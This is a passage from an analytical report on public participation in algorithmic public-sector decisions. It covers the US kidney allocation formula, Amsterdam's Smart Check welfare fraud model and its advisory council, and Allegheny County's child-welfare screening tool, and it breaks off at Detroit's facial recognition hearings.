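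Participants at a second forum, in St. Louis in 2009, suggested matching patients and donors by age as a simpler option. By 2011 this had become a plan to give the best fifth of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest, and to offer the rest first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The Age Discrimination Act restricts the use of age in federally funded programmes, and according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the government argued that the plan used age too explicitly. The committee consulted legal experts and dropped age matching.

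The compromise published in September 2012 kept the special rule for the best fifth of kidneys and returned to allocating the rest mainly by waiting time. It also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, even for patients who joined the list years later. The board approved the new rules in June 2013, and they took effect on December 4, 2014.

### How the formula ranks a patient

Each kidney gets a score from 0% to 100%, the Kidney Donor Profile Index, based on ten facts about the donor, such as age, weight and history of diabetes. A low score means the kidney will probably last longer than most. Each adult patient gets a score for estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS), and here too a low score is better. It depends on age, time on dialysis, any earlier transplant and diabetes. For a patient without diabetes, the formula is:

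0.047 × (years of age above 25) + 0.398 (if there was an earlier transplant) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.130 (if not yet on dialysis)

Diabetes adds 1.262 and lowers the other terms. A 50-year-old with no diabetes, dialysis or earlier transplant gets 0.047 × 25 + 0.130 = 1.305. When OPTN converted these results to percentages, that patient scored 18%, just inside the top fifth. A 30-year-old who has diabetes and has spent three years on dialysis gets a worse score of about 1.72.

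The kidney's score determines the order in which the system considers groups of patients. Points then rank the patients within each group, with one point for each year of waiting and extra points for things like having donated an organ. Suppose two local patients could use the same kidney. One is 32, in the top fifth for expected survival, and has waited two years. The other is 58, outside the top fifth, and has waited six. If the kidney scores 15%, the younger patient comes first, because at that score the system considers local patients in the top fifth before other local adults. If it scores 40%, both patients are in the same group, and the older one comes first with six points to the younger one's two.

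Patients whose immune systems would reject almost any donor's kidney rank near the top of the waiting list for every kidney. Under the old rules, the hardest to match received 0.09 compatible offers a year (about one every eleven years), compared with about 17 for patients without this problem.

The survival score is poor at predicting how long an individual recipient will live. Given two recipients, it picks the one who will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using all the available data would raise this only to about 71%. OPTN therefore used the score to divide patients into two broad groups rather than to rank them individually. This is also a technical argument against LYFT, which would have ranked individuals using predictions not much better than these.

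The score still depends heavily on age. OPTN/UNOS's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) stressed that the plan had no hard age limits, but it also found that every patient in the top fifth, the group with first call on the best kidneys, was 54 or younger. Their median age was 35.

### The price of the compromise

OPTN/UNOS's *Kidney Allocation Policy Proposal* (2012), a presentation given during the public comment period, compares the main options the committee had simulated. The table adds results for the old rules from a simulation that UNOS (2013) prepared for the board.

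| Rules | Life-years gained over the old rules, per year of transplants | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching, with the best kidneys matched by survival | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching alone | 14,044 | 45% |
| Compromise of 2012 | 8,380 | 52% |
| Old rules | 0 | about 59% |

Restricting the choice of formula can only lower the best attainable score. Compared with LYFT, the compromise gave up 17,414 life-years for each year of transplants, or about a year and a half per transplant. In return, people over 50, who made up 63% of the waiting list, got 52% of the kidneys instead of 29%. The committee called the result "a fair compromise", but it was comparing it with the most extreme option, in which people over 50 got only 10%.

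Patients' objections account for only part of this loss. Moving from LYFT to the 2011 plan lost 10,571 life-years, and the legal problem with age matching led to the loss of another 6,843, about two-fifths of the total. The simulations date from different stages of the work, so this split is approximate.

The table also exaggerates how much longer people would live. OPTN calculated the compromise's total of 144,676 life-years by multiplying the median lifespan after a transplant (12.73 years) by the number of transplants (11,365). It calculated the old rules' total of 136,296 the same way. These totals include the years that recipients would have lived without a transplant, so giving more kidneys to young people raises the total partly because young people live longer anyway.

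OPTN also estimated that the median benefit of a transplant over staying on the waiting list rose from 5.01 to 5.27 years. Multiplying by the number of transplants gives a net gain of about 2,100 life-years a year, a quarter of the published 8,380. The same calculation with the figures UNOS showed the board gives about 1,600. The 2008 plan shows a similar gap, with 10,268 more years lived after transplants but a net gain of only 3,402.

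The 11,457 extra years forecast in Dallas were probably also a net figure, since the plan aimed to maximise the difference between life with a transplant and life on dialysis. If so, the compromise gave up more than 9,000 net life-years annually compared with LYFT. This estimate is rougher than the one from the table, because the forecasts were about five years apart, but it comes closer to measuring what patients lost.

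The compromise was less favorable to older patients than the old rules, though Grawe's side had prevented a much larger shift. In the board's simulation, the new rules gave 723 fewer kidneys a year to people aged 50 and over and 686 more to adults under 50.

### What happened after 2014

Robinson reports that the racial gap in transplant rates narrowed greatly once the new rules began. Under the old rules, people with good access to doctors gained priority by joining the list earlier, which mostly benefited white patients. The new rules removed much of that advantage by counting waiting time from the start of dialysis.

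It is less clear whether the new rules produced the gain in life-years that simulations had predicted. Survival also depends on drugs, donors and which patients get transplants. The new rules gave priority to people who had spent years on dialysis or were hard to match, and these patients were at higher risk of dying after a transplant. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* suggests that middle-aged recipients may have accounted for a disproportionate share of the extra deaths after the change. This is a reason not to assume the predicted gain occurred, but it doesn't show that the formula failed, because some of those recipients might have died sooner without a transplant.

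The negotiators had also left a major inequality almost untouched. The rules offered most kidneys first within local zones, and in 2007 patients waited 8 to 10 years in New York City but only 2 in Albany, in the same state. The committee's 2012 proposal listed geographic variation among the old system's faults, yet Robinson read thousands of pages of records and found little discussion of changing the zones.

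Miriam Holman, a patient in New York City who needed a lung, sued in November 2017 because a lung from nearby New Jersey would go first to patients in that allocation zone. Within days, OPTN replaced the zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital. It did the same for kidneys in 2021, using circles with a radius of 250 nautical miles. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, a large transplant centre then received more offers and performed more transplants, but there were concerns about organ quality and about kidneys spending longer on ice.

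### Was it worth ten years?

Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) argues that the slow, open process is a better way to settle moral questions than leaving them to technical experts. He summarised the argument in a panel discussion published under the same title (Hendrix, 2023). Robinson found that people changed one another's views about what was fair, whereas he had expected officials to simply collect and measure public input. In his view, the process worked as well as it did because people produced plain-language summaries, charts and yearly audits, all of which take resources. An organisation separate from the one running the matching system did the audits and forecast the effects of proposed rules. In Dallas, people could see without understanding survival statistics that patients in their fifties would receive half as many transplants.

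The forecasts are the most persuasive part of this argument. They let a traffic engineer dispute a technical choice on equal terms, and the committee abandoned the plan he disputed. It's harder to say how much patients contributed to the change. Surgeons raised the same objection about age, hospitals had practical complaints, and government lawyers stopped the next plan. A committee of doctors might have reached a similar compromise on its own, perhaps sooner.

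Taking part also required time and knowledge that few patients had, and Robinson concedes that the transplant world did little to ease this burden. The final proposal drew 225 responses through the public comment website, fewer than one for every 400 people on the waiting list, and some came from organisations. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 121 to 96. Forty-three of the opponents were worried about older patients and 29 about people with polycystic kidney disease. The committee ordered more analysis but refused to change the survival score. It dropped a requirement that every patient choose in advance the worst kidney score they would accept. People whom no doctor had put on the list had even less chance of being heard.

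Patients had some formal power. Robinson describes bylaws that reserve at least a quarter of the board's seats for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families. These members vote on the final decision rather than only being consulted, but they can't win a vote without support from other members. According to OPTN/UNOS's *Report to the Board of Directors* (2013), there was also a patient committee on which 14 of the 23 members were candidates, donors or recipients, but its role was to advise.

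The delay also lost years of life. If the compromise gained 1,600 to 2,100 net life-years annually, keeping the old rules from the Dallas forum until December 2014 lost roughly 13,000 to 17,000. Some of that time had little to do with participation. Nobody had designed the compromise in 2007, and the network spent almost 18 months after the board's vote on data updates and other preparations. A supporter of LYFT could claim a far larger loss of about 80,000 life-years, because that plan might have started as early as December 2007 and was forecast to gain 11,457 life-years in each of the seven years that followed. But this assumes that the forecast was right and that donations would have stayed steady, which Abecassis doubted.

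A better criticism is that the argument about age delayed useful changes that had little to do with it. Patients with blood type B, many of them from ethnic minorities, wait longer than others, but some can safely take kidneys from donors with certain subtypes of blood type A. OPTN allowed local organisations to try this in 2001. Nine did, and published studies found that the transplants lasted about as long as others. The practice became national policy only with the rest of the package, thirteen years after the trial began. OPTN could have adopted this change much earlier without giving up the public debate about age.

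### The planned continuous score

In 2020, OPTN began designing another replacement, called continuous distribution. The present rules put patients in groups with sharp boundaries, so a tiny difference in the survival score can move someone behind hundreds of others. The new system would give each patient a single score, the sum of their points on all the criteria. OPTN asked the public how much each criterion should count.

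*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) describes the exercise, which ran online from January 27 to March 23, 2022. It covered eight criteria, including medical urgency, survival after the transplant, waiting time and distance from the donor. Participants saw two criteria at a time, each described as a patient, and rated how much more important one was than the other on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Eight criteria make 28 pairs to judge. For example, someone might rate urgency as three times as important as waiting time and six times as important as distance, and waiting time as twice as important as distance. The weights would then be 67%, 22% and 11%, a ratio of 6:2:1.

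Participants ranked medical urgency first and closeness to the donor hospital last. They strongly preferred an urgent patient to one who was an excellent match for long survival, so the principle behind the 2007 plan did badly. The wording probably contributed, because it described the urgent patient as someone who could no longer have dialysis and might soon die, a situation that one participant pointed out is rare. People can sensibly put that patient first and still care a great deal about long survival when choosing among everyone else.

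The 431 participants were also very unrepresentative of the public. About 65% worked at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients or their relatives, and 1% were members of the general public or others. Larkin warned that the exercise was not a public opinion survey. A second version of the results gave six groups equal weight, so about four people in the smallest group counted as much as some 280 hospital professionals.

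Participants in the exercise stated their values without seeing what those values would lead to. In Dallas, people had seen the effects of a plan before they judged it, and newer software could make that much easier. According to *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, researchers cut the time to simulate a year of transplants from over six hours to about 15 seconds. They simulated 50,000 possible policies and built a website where committee members could compare the results. With the same tool, patients could see how many kidneys each age group would receive under the weights they had just chosen.

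No kidney proposal has emerged so far. *A Year in Review* (2026), from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, says the agency ordered a pause in related work on continuous distribution. It wanted the network to deal first with organs allocated out of sequence, when organisations depart from the order the formula produces. The public's weighing of the criteria matters only if those organisations follow the list. In May 2026, HRSA's status page still listed the framework and the modelling as in process, with implementation expected to take about a year after a board vote.

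The board that is supposed to cast those votes has also changed. In 2025, eight members who represented patients and donors resigned. The American Society of Transplantation (AST) said their departure reflected growing concern that the federal reforms were making too little use of views like theirs. HRSA says the independently elected board it set up that year better represents patients and families. Its reforms also aim to shorten policy development, according to JD Supra's *GAO Recommends Reforms to Organ Transplantation Oversight*. Lungs already have a continuous score, and when the board changed it by emergency action, the OPTN put the new policy into effect before taking public comment, which it scheduled for within six months (OPTN, 2026).

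## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm and the advice to stop it

When Amsterdam built an algorithm to choose which benefit applications to investigate, the city's welfare recipients could only give advice, whereas patients and donors had reserved seats on the board that approved the American kidney formula. In March 2022, the recipients' representatives advised the city to stop the project. Officials acted on some of the criticism and continued for another 20 months. They then ended the project because they could not rule out discrimination, one of the dangers the representatives had raised.

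Over six years, Dutch national authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a fair system was possible, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

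### How Smart Check worked

A caseworker in Amsterdam reviews each benefit application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Investigations can delay money that people badly need, and more than half find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

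The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates how much each characteristic of an application adds to the applicant's risk score, so staff can see what raised the score. It used 15 characteristics, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and its developers tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit.

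The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned mostly from files that somebody had already found suspicious, and its training data included few of the unremarkable applications it would later need to avoid flagging.

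### The Participation Council

The Participation Council was an official advisory body, separate from the elected city council. Its founding regulation, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), allowed at most 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for benefit recipients themselves and the rest were for organisations acting for recipients, so these organisations could hold most of the seats. The Council could comment on any part of the city's welfare policy, whether or not officials had asked, and officials had to consider its advice explicitly. But it could not block a decision, or delay one by withholding advice. Under the regulation, the Council was to guard the quality of the service and increase public support for it, two aims that conflict when members think a plan is bad.

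City staff presented Smart Check to the Council in the autumn of 2021 and returned for two more meetings. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s. In March 2022, the Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists its main concerns:

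- Variables such as year of birth would discriminate.
- Processing this much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The developers responded by reducing the number of variables and removing age and others that might discriminate. The Council therefore influenced which data the model used, but not the city's decision to build it. Neither the city nor the journalists report how the model would have performed with those variables, so the case doesn't show whether the Council's objections lowered its accuracy.

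The complaint about democratic control proved fair, since elected city council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubts that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system and that members feared another scandal. He may be right about their feelings, but the Council gave reasons specific enough to check, and the city's tests soon supported its worry about discrimination.

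### Bias before and after the correction

In May 2022, two months after the Council's letter, the city ran the model on almost a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

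The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which is unusual. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

These comparisons use the city's measure of fairness, the share of all members of a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials chose it to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other measures are defensible, and Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much the choice matters.

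| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on every measure except the last, where a flag is more often wrong for a Dutch applicant. This can happen because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants' cases in this dataset were labelled worth investigating (about 60%, compared with 47% for Dutch applicants, inferred from the figures). When these rates differ, making a model more equal on one measure generally makes it less equal on another. The gap in rates might come from investigators' habits as much as from applicants' behaviour.

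The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating and more weight to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and characteristics associated with nationality. In testing, the model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the developers did not try to correct the gap between men and women, and a gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

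Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, warned officials about this kind of side effect. He argued that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Each subgroup is smaller than the last, so the unfairness gets harder to detect. De Zwart thought the city had used every recommended safeguard on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

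In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences for applicants. The bias had reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants.

### Two accounts of the pilot

The journalists concluded that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying the applications that should be flagged. But according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the platform's summary gives no counts and doesn't define its measures.

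Officials and journalists may mean different things by "fewer false positives". In an invented example, caseworkers would have flagged 112 of 1,600 applications, 62 of them wrongly, while the model flagged 160, 83 of them wrongly. The share of flags that are wrong falls from 55% to 52%, but 21 more people are wrongly flagged. An official could call the lower share an improvement, while a journalist could call the higher number of people wrongly flagged a failure. The city may also have counted only the mistakes that remained after an employee had checked the model's flags.

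Neither account has a good baseline. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, as Lighthouse Reports points out, so the city could compare it only with the caseworkers' earlier record. Employees checked the model's flags, but they knew its output, so their judgement was not independent.

A bias test can be inconclusive even with a 22% gap. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 98 of 800 women and 80 of 800 men. The rate for women would be about 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. It would then be reasonable for the city to call the result inconclusive and for the journalists to report that the test had not shown the model to be fair.

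The journalists' account of the model's effectiveness is better documented. The city ran their tests on the real data and gave them the totals, which the journalists published with their code. However, the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists plausibly attribute the extra flags to a threshold that was too low for ordinary applications. Raising it would have been easy, but would not necessarily have removed the bias. The pilot is therefore good evidence that this model was not ready, but weaker evidence that no such model could work.

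### The argument from a 3% fraud rate

The Council had also argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Such a low rate makes accurate flagging very difficult. For example, a hypothetical tool might catch 80% of fraud and wrongly flag 10% of honest applications. Of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent and 970 honest. The tool would correctly flag 24 and wrongly flag 97, so about four out of five flags would be wrong.

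However, the city was looking for any error worth investigating, which includes honest mistakes that would lead to the wrong payment as well as fraud. If 10% of applications contained such errors, the same tool would flag 80 correctly and 90 wrongly, a much better result.

The city's figures suggest that the wider category was not much larger in practice. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. If both figures describe the same applications, caseworkers found errors in fewer than 3.5% of them, close to the Council's 3%. The true rate would be higher if caseworkers missed many errors. The city could have checked this by investigating a random sample.

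In the dataset behind the table above, the original model caught about 44% of the Dutch applicants worth investigating and wrongly flagged 26% of the others. If it did equally well on 100 applicants of whom only 7 were worth investigating, it would flag 3 people correctly and 24 wrongly. Ordinary applications are probably easier to clear than the ones in that dataset, so this is too pessimistic as a forecast. But it helps explain how a model could do well in testing and then flag too many people in the pilot.

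A low rate also makes the job hard for caseworkers, who were wrong more often than not. With a 3% rate, the hypothetical tool could wrongly flag no more than about 2.5% of honest applications if half its flags were to be right. That standard is demanding but not impossible. The Council's figure is a good reason to insist on very few false positives, but it does not show that every algorithm would be worse than the existing process. A precise tool would still not resolve the Council's privacy objection, because it would process every applicant's data.

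### What a veto would have been worth

If the Council's advice had been binding, the project would have ended in March 2022. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. If it spent this money evenly from 2019 or 2020 to November 2023, stopping in March 2022 would have saved roughly €180,000 to €240,000. It would also have spared the people the pilot wrongly flagged. IJmker recalls discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to meet residents in person.

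The city, however, hoped to save €2.4 million a year, a figure from its own forecast. Spending another €240,000 was financially worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-ten chance of producing a single year's savings. This argument would not have persuaded the Council, which objected on grounds of rights.

A veto just before the pilot would also have prevented people from learning how the model performed. The pilot showed the city that a correction that works on old applications may not work on new ones. Without it, the developers could have said for years that the Council had blocked a system fairer and more accurate than caseworkers. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists greater fairness and accuracy as advantages, although it also records that the algorithm is out of use.

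The most useful discovery was that the caseworkers were biased too. The city could have learned this without the algorithm, by comparing whom caseworkers had flagged with what investigators found. Elected members had already asked how the welfare department prevented bias in handling applications, and the city had written to them about it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). When journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing process, she replied that the Participation Council had "always said that". But the city collected the figures for this comparison while developing the model, and might not have done so otherwise.

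Finding a bias doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. At the UWV, the national benefits agency, an internal analysis found that the fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The board received the analysis in December, according to *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026), but the minister called for an investigation only after the press reported it the following October.

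Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped Smart Check because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, was uneasy about the decision because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured. The caseworkers don't meet the alderman's standard either. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts said that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, and that discrimination can only really be established once it has happened. Requiring certainty therefore amounts to banning algorithms for this purpose.

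Some people want such a ban. De Zwart doubts that it is legitimate to use past behaviour to judge what citizens will do, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply. Amnesty International wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms immediately and lawmakers to prohibit them (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). De Koning and others on the project thought the pilot showed that more work was needed, and wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

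A veto limited to live use would have preserved more of the evidence. The city could have run the model in the background on new applications while caseworkers made their usual decisions, then had investigators recheck the model's flags without consequences for applicants, as they did in 2022. This would have supplied the comparison that the pilot lacked. Members who objected to the city processing the data at all would not have been satisfied, and the Council might have refused live use whatever the results. Recipients bear the harm of a wrong investigation, which is an argument for giving the Council that power. But its 15 members, appointed by the city's executive, would have overruled elected officials on behalf of around 35,000 recipients.

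### After Smart Check

Groot Wassink announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023. On December 12, the city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, and the elected city council agreed in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the Council was not functioning properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and the alderman had just done what the Council recommended, which weakens any suspicion raised by the timing. When elected members confirmed the end of Smart Check on April 17, 2024, the Participation Council no longer existed and could not comment.

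For about a year, the city consulted recipients' organisations informally. It then replaced the old Council with the Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam, which has 6 to 12 members. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the new body gets more practical help, including staff to write up its advice as members wish. Former members of the old Council cannot join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes everyone who dealt with Smart Check as a member. In October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) opened membership to former recipients, professionals and volunteers with relevant experience. The city aims to keep at least six seats for current recipients and their organisations.

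Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again. If a later administration decides otherwise, the new council can advise against the plan, and the city must consider that advice but need not follow it.

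## Advisory and binding powers over police and child-welfare systems

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise officials to stop Smart Check but could not force them to. Local governments in the United States have given residents different amounts of power over systems with similarly serious consequences. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the child-welfare agency held meetings about a risk score but kept the power to decide. In Detroit, residents opposed police facial recognition at public hearings, and the city council renewed the contract anyway. In Oakland, California, the city can't acquire a surveillance technology until a volunteer commission has reviewed it and the city council has approved it.

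Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, compare these cases using 22 documents. They argue that agencies record the public input that fits their forms and lose the input that would constrain them most, such as demands not to deploy a system. They call this the legibility trap.

### Allegheny's screening tool

Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports about children to investigate. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) describes how the tool uses county records about the family to produce a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. If the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, the county investigates by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. State law requires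 an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the law defines it, so the score affects only the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's score predicts whether a court will remove a child from home. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* instead describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Removal is a proxy label for harm, and it also depends on past decisions by caseworkers and judges. The first version of the tool also predicted new reports about the same child. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could point to something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

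The county says it held six meetings about the project, including three early ones to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". Pandey and Saxena used a consultant's evaluation to identify these stakeholders as agency staff and leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Some of them could speak for families, but none of the documents Pandey and Saxena read lists as a participant any family whose data the tool uses.

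At the community meetings, presenters explained that the tool used only data the county already collected and owned. This addressed privacy concerns, but not the objection that the county treats poverty as a sign of danger. Pandey and Saxena report that Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues heard this objection in a 2019 study with affected families. Two members of the 2019 research team had helped build the tool, so the objection reached its developers, but only after the launch. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that considered the objection.

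Families might not have vetoed the tool even if they could have. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that families and child-welfare workers in studies of affected communities saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools.

### The argument for the most accurate instrument

The county asked two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, to review the ethics of its plan. In *Ethical Analysis* (2017), they approved the plan and argued that declining to use the most accurate predictor would itself raise "significant ethical issues".

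Their argument starts from the fact that screeners have to make these decisions with or without a tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 reports include 100 children in danger. Screeners working alone investigate 450 families and find 60 of these children, while screeners using a tool investigate the same number and find 75. Refusing the tool would then leave 15 more children in danger and send investigators to 15 more families whose children are safe. Anyone who refused it would owe those children and families an explanation. The argument is particularly strong in child welfare, because young children can't come to a meeting and parents under investigation may have different interests from their children.

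Dare and Gambrill's conditions were trained staff, continued monitoring, enough money, and services that helped families, since better prediction does little good if the help that follows doesn't work. They also distinguished the tool from predictive policing, arguing that police who search young Black men because of past searches add to a biased record, whereas a child-welfare visit can establish a family's situation and lead to support. This distinction is less convincing to a parent who knows that the visit could lead a court to take their child.

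Dare and Gambrill's review also discusses consent, stigma, racial disparities and relatives' data, so Pandey and Saxena are unfair to say it works entirely within a framework of predictive accuracy. But Dare and Gambrill don't ask whether the county should count signs of poverty as risk, or who should decide. When they mention the link between poverty and maltreatment, they mainly observe that people were already drawing negative conclusions from it.

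The county could also choose which parts of the experts' advice to follow. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with the argument about accuracy, hired two evaluators and restricted the score to trained staff who needed it. It considered consent and privacy irrelevant because it already had the right to use the data. It also promised that the score would never override a worker's judgement, although investigating the highest-scoring cases by default makes that judgement harder to exercise.

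### Accuracy and the racial gap

Dare and Gambrill's argument depends on the tool being more accurate than the screeners. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues tested this in 2022 and also examined the tool's effect on racial disparities. They calculated that the tool alone would have sent investigators to 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Screeners using the tool reduced the gap to 9 points, partly by considering circumstances the score left out.

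The county then sent the researchers corrected data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations for reports where screeners had a choice.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
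| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The finding about race held after the data were corrected, but the finding about accuracy reversed. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and screeners using it were right for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the analysis shows which is more accurate.

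Part of the difficulty is that the screener's decision affects the outcome. When a screener closes a report, nobody visits the home, so the child is less likely to be removed and the decision tends to look correct even if the child was in danger. This weakens the claim that refusing the tool would mean choosing more errors, though it doesn't prove that the tool was inaccurate.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool-only scenario is purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to work without people. The scenario also depends on the cut-off. It assumes an investigation for every child the tool rated high-risk, or 58% of children. If the county had investigated only those whose scores triggered the default, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

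The better baseline for judging the county's decision to adopt the tool is what screeners did before. In the corrected data, the gap barely changed from that baseline. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger improvement in records from 2010 to 2020. Reports involving Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and this gap fell by 31% after the county adopted the tool. The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%.

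Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool. The estimate for investigations assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without it. The authors could check removals better, because they could compare reports the tool affected with reports that the law required the county to investigate anyway.

*Better Together?* (2025) similarly found, in an experiment outside Allegheny, that giving child-protection workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Discussing an earlier version of the study, Rittenhouse and colleagues add that hospital admissions for child injuries fell, but that only 4% of the children involved with child protection at the study site were Black. In Allegheny, more than half of reports involve a Black child.

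The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that Allegheny's tool widened the racial gap in practice. It also suggests that somebody should be able to disregard a score, since screeners' decisions were more equal than the tool's would have been. But the screeners work for the agency, so their decisions are weak evidence of what families would have done with the same power. Although the gap narrowed, the share of Black children whom the county investigated hardly changed, which would disappoint a family that wanted the agency to intervene less.

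The county's web page still describes the tool as in use. Other governments have abandoned similar tools without giving residents a veto. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Oregon stopped using its tool in 2022 and California dropped plans for one, partly because of concerns about race.

### Detroit's hearings

Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition software in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval, according to Pandey and Saxena. The police used the software with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. By 2020, a coalition of civil rights groups had organised opposition at several council hearings.

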